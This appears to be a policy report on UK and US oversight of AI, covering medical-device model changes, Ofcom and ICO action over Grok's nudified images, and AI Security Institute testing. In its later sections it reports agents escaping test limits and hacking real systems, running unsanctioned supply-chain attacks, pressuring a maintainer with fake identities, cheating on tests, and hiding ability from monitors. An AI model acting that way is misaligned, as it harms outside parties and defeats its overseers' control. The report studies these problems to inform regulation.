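Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads a patient's notes and blood results and names the most likely diagnosis for a doctor to confirm. The tool is built on a frontier model that the company pays to use over the internet. An Approved Body has certified the tool as a Class IIa device. The model's developer then announces that it will switch the model off in three months and offers a newer one.

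The company has to work out whether this is a significant change, which would need a fresh assessment. The MHRA found that the type of technical change does not determine whether it is significant. Existing guidance is old and scattered, and Approved Bodies decide case by case. In this example the new model would produce every diagnosis, so the company would struggle to call the change minor.

Before switching, the company should check at least four things:

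- whether the tool is still accurate, including for groups of patients on whom the old model did well
- whether it invents facts or gives advice beyond its intended purpose
- whether doctors still question its answers, since a more fluent model may be more persuasive
- whether its risk assessment, instructions and monitoring plan still fit the product

The Approved Body then reviews the evidence and decides whether it can certify the changed tool. The hospital should also review its own safety arrangements. The MHRA oversees the system and can step in if the product is unsafe, but it does not routinely retest the tool.

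The frontier developer does not have to take part. Device law puts the duties on the company that sells the tool, and that company can get information about the new model only if its contract requires the developer to provide it or the developer chooses to share it. If the old model becomes unavailable before the assessment is finished, the company may have to withdraw the tool temporarily.

A change plan could make this faster. NHS England wrote one for Safe Summarisation that covers replacing the underlying model as well as smaller changes, such as new instructions to the model. Each kind of change needs specified evidence and sign-off by a person. A change cannot go ahead if the tool invents too much or leaves too much out. A new model from the same family may count as a minor change, while one that reasons differently may count as major. NHS England also found that using another AI model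 to mark the summaries was not enough on its own, so clinicians still have to calibrate the results.

Under the draft regulations, an Approved Body would examine such a plan before the product went on sale. The company could then replace the model without a full reassessment, as long as the change stayed within the plan. These provisions do not cover Class I devices, because no Approved Body oversees them.

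Suppose the patient then types the same blood results into a general chatbot running on the same new model. No Approved Body has examined the chatbot's medical answers. Its developer offers it as a general assistant, so it is not ordinarily a medical device and falls outside the MHRA's powers. The developer can replace the model overnight without showing anyone how well the new one interprets blood tests.

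The line between a general chatbot and a medical device can blur. When workshop participants considered Numan's weight-loss products, they were comfortable with general advice about diet, but not with software that stored a person's history and explained that person's test results. A developer could add the same features to a chatbot one at a time without ever announcing a medical purpose. Until the chatbot counts as a device, it faces far weaker checks than the hospital tool, even though a doctor reviews the hospital tool's answers and a patient using the chatbot at home may have nobody to ask.

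### Should frontier models need approval like new drugs?

One way to close this gap would be to require approval for the model itself. Proposals to regulate AI like drugs predate the current bills in Congress that would require review of frontier models. In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", after the US Food and Drug Administration. In May 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate committee that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute examined the idea for general-purpose models in *Safe before sale*.

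Under US law, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962 it also required companies to prove that a drug works, normally through controlled trials. If the evidence is inadequate, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

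The comparison is strongest on the burden of proof. A frontier developer knows more about its model than any official does and can afford to test it. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, any more than patients can judge whether a pill will damage their liver. UK device law already puts the burden of proof on manufacturers for similar reasons.

The comparison is weaker on intended use. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and weighs its benefits against its risks for those patients. It may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. A frontier model has no single use whose benefits a regulator could weigh against the model's risks, and the skill that helps a company find vulnerabilities in its own software also helps attackers find them.

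Supporters can answer that a regulator need not approve every use of a model. It could check only for a few severe dangers, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons. American doctors may already prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never considered, but the doctor takes responsibility for that choice, and most chatbot users have no such adviser. A review limited to severe dangers looks workable, but it would be closer to the 1938 law, which covered only safety, than to modern drug approval.

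Drug trials also have an agreed endpoint, the result that researchers plan to measure, such as survival after five years. Tests of frontier models have no equivalent. Scale AI can count how many dangerous chemistry questions a model answers correctly, but nobody has established what score would show that it is too dangerous to release.

Drug regulators partly solve this problem too, by sometimes accepting a substitute measure, such as lower blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes. Researchers can also run controlled experiments on AI. In a study published in 2024, OpenAI gave biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such experiments are better evidence than a quiz. But doctors trust blood pressure as a measure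 because long experience links it to strokes. No comparable record links model tests to attacks, so officials would have to set the pass mark largely by judgement.

The hardest problem is how quickly AI changes. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that regulation was based on the long development time of medicines, while AI has "a much faster development cycle", according to HTN. A developer may update its model many times a year, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval.

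Drug companies can change their factories without repeating the FDA's full review. They need approval before making major manufacturing changes but can report minor ones in their annual reports. A frontier developer could similarly agree with officials which updates may go ahead after passing set tests. This would suit small corrections better than a new training run, which may give a model abilities that nobody thought to test for. By contrast, NHS England can specify in advance what a good discharge summary contains.

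New models would therefore still need a full review, and the FDA usually aims to review a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application. Open models caught up with closed ones faster than that on the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, so a foreign developer could release an open model with similar hacking ability while a closed one was waiting for approval.

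## Grok: UK regulators respond to a model already in use

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through its own app and website, or on X, the social network Musk also controls. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking the Grok account to undress women in photographs other people had posted, and Grok published the results as public replies. Some of the images showed children. X and xAI could add image editing without seeking anyone's approval, whereas a company selling diagnostic software may need a certificate before its product reaches patients.

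Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe* puts the total at 3 million "nudified" images in 11 days, which overstates the evidence. The figure is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudity, and did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented. But even if only 1% of the 3 million were illegal, that would be 30,000 illegal images.

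### The regulators' timeline

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). The ICO opened a separate investigation in February.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain how it is protecting UK users. |
| 7 January | The ICO confirms that it has asked X and xAI for urgent information. |
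| 9 January | X and xAI reply to Ofcom. |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X. |
| 15 January | Ofcom welcomes X's statement that it has taken measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people, but keeps the investigation open. |
| 3 February | The ICO opens formal investigations into X and xAI. Ofcom explains that it cannot investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. |
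| 6 February | Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, becomes a crime. |
| February and March | Ofcom's researchers examine Grok on X. |
| 29 April | The Crime and Policing Act becomes law, with a power to regulate more chatbots. |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content. |
| 8 December | Ministers open a consultation on using the new power. |

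In January, it was already a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent or to make a sexual image of a child. But the new law against creating intimate images of adults without consent was not in force for most of the first six weeks, so it did not yet apply to someone who used Grok to make such an image and kept it private.

Ofcom's researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates when it plans new research. They started after X had announced its changes, so they studied a different version of Grok from the one that caused the scandal. For the earlier version, Ofcom must rely largely on evidence from X and records other people made at the time.

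### Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group, so it had several duties that applied to Grok's images:

- It had to assess the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and assess it again before making any significant change to the service.
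- It had to take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.
- It had to take illegal content down swiftly once it knew about it.
- It had to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography.

The duty to reassess risk before a significant change is the closest the Act comes to a pre-release review. However, the company does the assessment itself and can launch the change without showing Ofcom the result. Ofcom can demand the assessment later and penalise the company if the assessment is missing or inadequate. Ofcom has not announced whether X did an assessment before letting users edit photographs with Grok.

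Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are good enough; it does not order platforms to remove particular posts. Under the Act, it first gathers evidence through information requests, which the company must answer accurately and on time. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke its duties, it issues a provisional notice. The company can then respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision.

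At the end of that process, Ofcom can order changes and fine the company. The maximum fine is 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more. If a very serious breach continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocking, and that it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

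Whether these powers reach a chatbot depends on what the chatbot is doing at the time:

| What the chatbot does | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Posts an image where other users can see it, as Grok did on X | The service has duties to prevent and remove illegal content |
| Searches several websites to answer a question | The service has a search engine's duties for the results |
| Makes a pornographic image in a private chat | The service must use age checks to keep children out |
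| Makes any other image in a private chat, without searching | Nothing, even if the image is illegal |

If a man asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photograph, Ofcom can investigate the safeguards on X. If he makes the same picture in the standalone Grok app and emails it to her, the police can pursue him for sharing it, but Ofcom cannot investigate xAI for letting him make it. At most, Ofcom can examine whether the app has proper age checks for pornography. In February it was still deciding whether to open a case against xAI on that point.

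### The Information Commissioner's powers

Data protection law applies whether or not a chatbot has other users. A recognisable photograph of someone is personal data, and a company that uses it must do so lawfully, fairly and transparently. The ICO is therefore investigating xAI as well as X. It said it would analyse Grok's technical design choices and safeguards, including those made during the model's development.

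The ICO's case is therefore more interesting for the sector-based approach. In the fictional case of Ms Smith, who was rejected by a biased recruitment tool, it was unclear whether any regulator could make the foreign developer correct its model. In the Grok case, a sector regulator is examining a foreign developer's model directly, because the alleged harm involves misuse of personal data. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that ten other developers changed their data practices after dealing with the ICO.

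Data protection law also requires a company to assess, in advance, the impact of any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. If the company cannot reduce that risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. As with X's duties under the Online Safety Act, the company makes the first judgement, so one that wrongly decides its new feature is low-risk will not consult the ICO.

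The ICO has the same powers over xAI as over the makers of recruitment tools. It can carry out a compulsory audit and fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Enforcing its decisions abroad can be slow. The ICO fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022, and three years later the two were still in court over whether the ICO had jurisdiction.

### No findings and no fines

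By December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the ICO had announced a finding or a fine over Grok's images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open, with no provisional decision.

Ofcom did find one fault. In certain circumstances, account holders who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X that was supposed to be behind an age check. X corrected this immediately. It was the clearest correction to come out of nine months of investigation, but Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom set aside its questions about child safety duties, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

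X's own changes came much earlier. Besides the measures it announced in January, it promised to block some image requests in countries where they were illegal. It is hard to tell how well these changes worked. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit AI-generated images still on xAI's platform in June. That is bad for the women pictured, but leaving old images online is a different failure from making new ones, so the article does not prove that the January measures failed.

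Jess Asato, a Labour MP, began legal action against xAI in June over sexualised images and videos of her, according to Computer Weekly.

### Closing the gap for chatbots

Ministers accepted that the Online Safety Act treated similar chatbots differently. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explained that services remained unregulated if they answered only from their underlying model and did not let users share content. The government added a remedy to a crime bill already before Parliament.

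Under section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can use regulations to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to any internet service that can generate content with AI. For example, they could require xAI to assess the risks of the standalone Grok app, and could allow Ofcom to fine the company if it failed to. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told MPs that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. But xAI has no new duty until ministers make the regulations and Parliament approves them.

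The Act gave ministers until 31 December 2026 to put draft regulations before Parliament or report on progress. On 8 December ministers opened a seven-week consultation, announced in DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The gap Ofcom described in February 2026 will therefore still be open a year later.

Other parts of the Act are more direct. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes a duty on platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and a new offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. The offence would be easier to apply to an app that only makes such images than to a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer could argue that it supplied the product for other purposes.

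Critics in Parliament wanted stronger regulation. According to Parallel Parliament, one objection in the Lords debate in March was that the chatbot power covered only illegal content and added duties to a system "lacking in speed and effective enforcement". In April, MPs voted down a proposal to make it a crime to develop a harmful chatbot (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

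### Did the regulators act quickly?

Ofcom started quickly. It opened a formal investigation one week after first contacting X, and two weeks before the European Commission opened its own. X announced its changes three days after Ofcom's investigation began. Ofcom did not have to wait for Parliament to pass an AI law or create an AI regulator.

X might have made those changes without Ofcom. Governments and regulators in France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Australia were also taking action, and Liz Kendall, then the UK technology secretary, had publicly demanded a swift investigation. But the threat of a fine from Ofcom worth a tenth of X's revenue probably contributed.

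The counterargument is that all of this happened after people had been hurt. Removing a picture from X does not delete the copies that strangers have saved. Ofcom also had reason to look at the company earlier, because more than 30 MPs and peers had asked it to investigate X in November 2025, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery*.

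Reaching a decision has been the slow part. Ofcom argues that a fair process makes its decisions more likely to survive a challenge, and it warned in February that investigations typically take months. But BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had concluded by June that Grok's deepfakes broke Canadian law. The commissioner could not impose a fine, which may have made the case simpler. The delay in Britain also matters for future releases. X had a legal duty to assess the risk before it changed its service, and companies are less likely to take that duty seriously if nobody has paid a penalty a year after a scandal this large.

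### What a review before release would have caught

A reviewer could have found the problem in minutes by giving Grok a photograph of a clothed adult and asking it to remove the clothes. The risk was already public by August 2025, when The Verge reported that xAI's video generator had produced topless footage of Taylor Swift for a journalist who had not asked for nudity. A review that only informed xAI of the risk would therefore have added little. To prevent the harm, officials would probably have needed the power to hold the feature back until xAI fixed it.

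Officials reviewing the model before release would also have needed to examine how X planned to use it. The images spread so widely because X let strangers alter almost any photograph with a few words and published the result under the original post. Officials who tested the model by itself would have seen that it could undress people in photographs, but might not have known about X's plans. A review held only when a developer releases a new model could also miss a feature that the developer adds to an existing one.

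Testing whether a model can generate images of child abuse is harder, because a successful test creates illegal material. The government added clauses to the crime bill that let companies and other responsible testers run these tests without committing an offence. A peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* objected that the clauses gave "permission, not obligation", and supported an amendment to make such risk assessments compulsory and require companies to deal with the risks within 14 days.

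The American reviews would almost certainly have missed Grok's images because CAISI's tests and the voluntary federal review that began in June 2026 both concentrate on national security dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. An image generator could pass all these tests and still digitally undress people in photographs. US federal law deals with this harm mainly after publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes sharing such images a crime, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

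## The UK AI Security Institute: testing before release without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets access to models before the public does, whereas Ofcom and the ICO began examining Grok after it had publicly generated images that undressed people. AISI tests whether frontier models could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and increasingly whether the models do harmful things without being asked.

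### How the testing began

AISI grew out of a government taskforce, and Rishi Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At the summit, several leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before release. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. That autumn and winter, the two institutes published joint results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

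Developers have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from specialists who may find faults their own staff missed, and a government's findings are more believable than a company's claims about its own product. AISI can also compare models from rival companies. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023.

### What developers let AISI do

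AISI announced research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities and tests of safeguards. The memorandum of understanding that ministers signed with OpenAI in July 2025 is not legally binding.

The published evaluations give a better idea of the access AISI gets in practice. It has tested a pre-release "snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy saved during development that may differ from the released version. Test periods can be short. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

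AISI can also test models without some of their safeguards. Developers normally run filters called cyber classifiers alongside a model to block requests or actions that look like hacking. With these filters off, AISI can measure the model's full hacking ability. An attacker who bypassed the filters or stole the weights could use that ability, but an ordinary customer should not be able to.

In other work, AISI leaves the safeguards on and tries to break them. In February 2026 it described an automated method for defeating the best-defended systems. It has also tested the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own models, which an outsider could not do without the developers' help.

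This access looked less secure in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Less than two months later, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so any refusal by OpenAI was temporary.

### Claude Mythos Preview

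Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. It said the model was exceptionally good at hacking. This claim was alarming, but it was also good publicity for Anthropic. AISI had early access to the model and could check the claim.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

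A real attack on a company involves many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

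The network was an easy target because no defenders responded to the attack and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview before AISI published these results, so it is hard to credit AISI with that decision. The evaluation was more useful as independent confirmation that Anthropic was not simply exaggerating. AISI also concluded from the results that it needed harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up, scoring 71.4% on expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in a comparison reported by the technology news site The Decoder. The difference was within the margin of error.

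### The July test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI compared an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models. It was not reviewing a forthcoming release. The classifiers were off, and the models had open internet access so they could download tools.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent working on a long task without supervision acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

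In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The agents were trying to complete the task AISI had given them. Faulty instructions led some to believe there was no legitimate solution, and nobody had told them to leave outside systems alone. These problems do not fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

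AISI's own precautions were also weak. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed only on the 28th, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, less capable models, and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough.

This test led to clearer changes than the one on Mythos Preview, though the changes were to AISI's own testing practices. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access. AISI is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

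### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI then tested whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same kind of thing. This time other AI models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The classifiers were off again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the testing took place before the model was publicly released.

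Astra's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out a full attack on an unrelated simulated software project, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI gave it fewer tests.

A clearer instruction reduced full attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack. AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not on a list was off limits. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.

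By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking problems and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

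Both results can be right. OpenAI planted its shortcut in two services and warned that a score of zero there did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI used different targets, and its headline figure counts only completed attacks, so Astra may have scored worse partly because it was better at completing them. OpenAI's figures alone would still have been too reassuring, which is a good argument for outside testing.

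OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its classifiers on and an extra system for monitoring the model's behaviour. The company had strengthened its safeguards because of its own findings about Astra's hacking ability and an incident in its tests that July, so it is unclear how much AISI's work contributed. The public learned of the 29.2% figure on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release.

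### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building its harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The range simulates a company network that follows many good security practices. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had no deliberately planted route.

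| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models had their safeguards off, so the table does not show what a customer could do with them.

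AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only days before OpenAI released it, and published its results about two weeks later, on 1 December. The results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The main response came from the NCSC, which told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. This advice was sensible but would have been more useful before the launch.

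### What happens to the findings

AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can fix faults before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. The clearest published examples come from tests of safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. Anthropic said one attack discovered by AISI had led the company to redesign part of its safeguards.

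AISI also advises the government. It wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

The public usually learns AISI's test results after a model's release. AISI published its results on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after release, and those on o1 about two weeks after. The gaps for the two Astra models were similar. A delay gives the developer time to fix weaknesses that attackers could use, but it also prevents customers and MPs from using the findings to argue against a release.

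AISI cannot require a developer to provide a model or a particular version of it, publish test results, or respond to its findings. It also cannot delay or stop a release.

If AISI thought a model was too dangerous and the developer disagreed, AISI could try to persuade the company, warn ministers or publish its evidence. Ministers could then ask the company to wait, as Kanishka Narayan did in general terms in October.

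Depending on goodwill could also make AISI reluctant to criticise companies that could deny it access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow, and some fear that AISI would lose its access if a new law passed. The Astra results are some evidence that AISI has kept its independence. It published an unflattering figure about OpenAI's most important product, and OpenAI gave it the next version to test six weeks later. But the public cannot see which tests AISI decided not to run, or which findings it kept private.

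### The limits of testing before release

Success in these tests is much stronger evidence than failure. When GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, it clearly has the ability. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may not have given it enough time, enough money or good instructions.

AISI's April results for Mythos Preview, for example, no longer described the model a month later, although Anthropic had kept the name. In April, the model solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second range, called Cooling Tower. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, tested a month later, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each time, the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but the Cooling Tower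 result is harder to attribute to luck.

Even an unchanged model can do better if it is allowed to use more tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In April, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A criminal gang or a foreign government could use more, so a low score from a test with a low token limit is not very reassuring.

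Predicting the next model's abilities is even harder. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The newest models then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

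A model that detects it is being tested could deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows that Astra can hide its ability, but not that it does so on its own. But such monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there.

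Behavioural tests can err in either direction, because a model might behave well if it suspects it is being watched, or attack a target because it thinks the target is fake. AISI acknowledged that the second possibility may explain some of Astra's simulated attacks, so 29.2% could overestimate what it would do in real life. It would still be unwise to dismiss the result altogether, because the agents in the July incident were on the real internet, although AISI could not be certain when they understood that their actions were real.

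Cheating can also distort a model's score. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to complete its cyber tests by breaking the rules or going outside the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.6% of tests. Testers who check only whether the model got the answer could mistake a cheat for a skilled attack.

### Why release may be too late

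In 2026, several models caused trouble while developers or testers still had them, but all of these tests are based on the assumption that the danger begins when customers get the model.

The best-known case came in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents on difficult hacking problems. Several agents communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, escaped the limits of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked which rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

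AISI's own incident followed within weeks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same day as AISI. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

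A review just before release would have come too late to prevent any of this. Developers need to give agents tools, and sometimes internet access, to test their abilities and get useful work from them. They also tend to run new models without the filters used in the customer version. An unreleased model can therefore be more dangerous than the released version, even though far fewer people use it.

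OpenAI drew much the same conclusion about Astra. Before the launch, it paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet new security requirements. It encrypted saved copies of Astra and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, with staff on call to stop it. OpenAI also required Astra to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it, and at first gave only some of them access.

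Those checks come before internal use, which is a more useful point than release. But OpenAI designed them, ran them and decided whether Astra had passed. A company that planned to use a model only internally might never offer it to AISI. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified gaps including the lack of controls on training and internal use, of compulsory incident reports, and of a power to stop a dangerous model.

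Earlier government testing would have drawbacks. A model changes throughout training, so officials would have to repeat their tests or risk relying on results for a version that no longer exists. Repeated testing would take more staff, and perhaps evaluators based inside the companies, as some in Congress propose. Sending unfinished models to outside testers also gives more people access to versions with few safeguards. AISI's July incident happened during a government test, on government systems. OpenAI has since said it will recommend security controls to outside organisations that run its riskier evaluations.

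## The June 2026 executive order: voluntary federal review in the United States

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the companies training the largest AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found. His order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), did not require them to hand over models for testing. That November the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship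 and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. By mid-2025 the federal government could still test models if their developers agreed, but it could no longer demand reports on them.

### How Mythos Preview changed the administration's position

For its first year, the Trump administration treated most AI regulation as an obstacle to beating China. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that AISI found could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. The legal news site Mondaq says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the new policy, because such models could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help.

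The administration could act more easily on the danger of AI-assisted hacking than on most of the dangers that worry AI's critics. The government and American banks, hospitals and power companies all own many vulnerable computers. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then fix it. Officials therefore had a reason, unrelated to slowing the industry down, to want early access to new models.

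Top officials quickly joined the discussions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relays a report that the first response to Mythos involved officials including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

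Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. His decision reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

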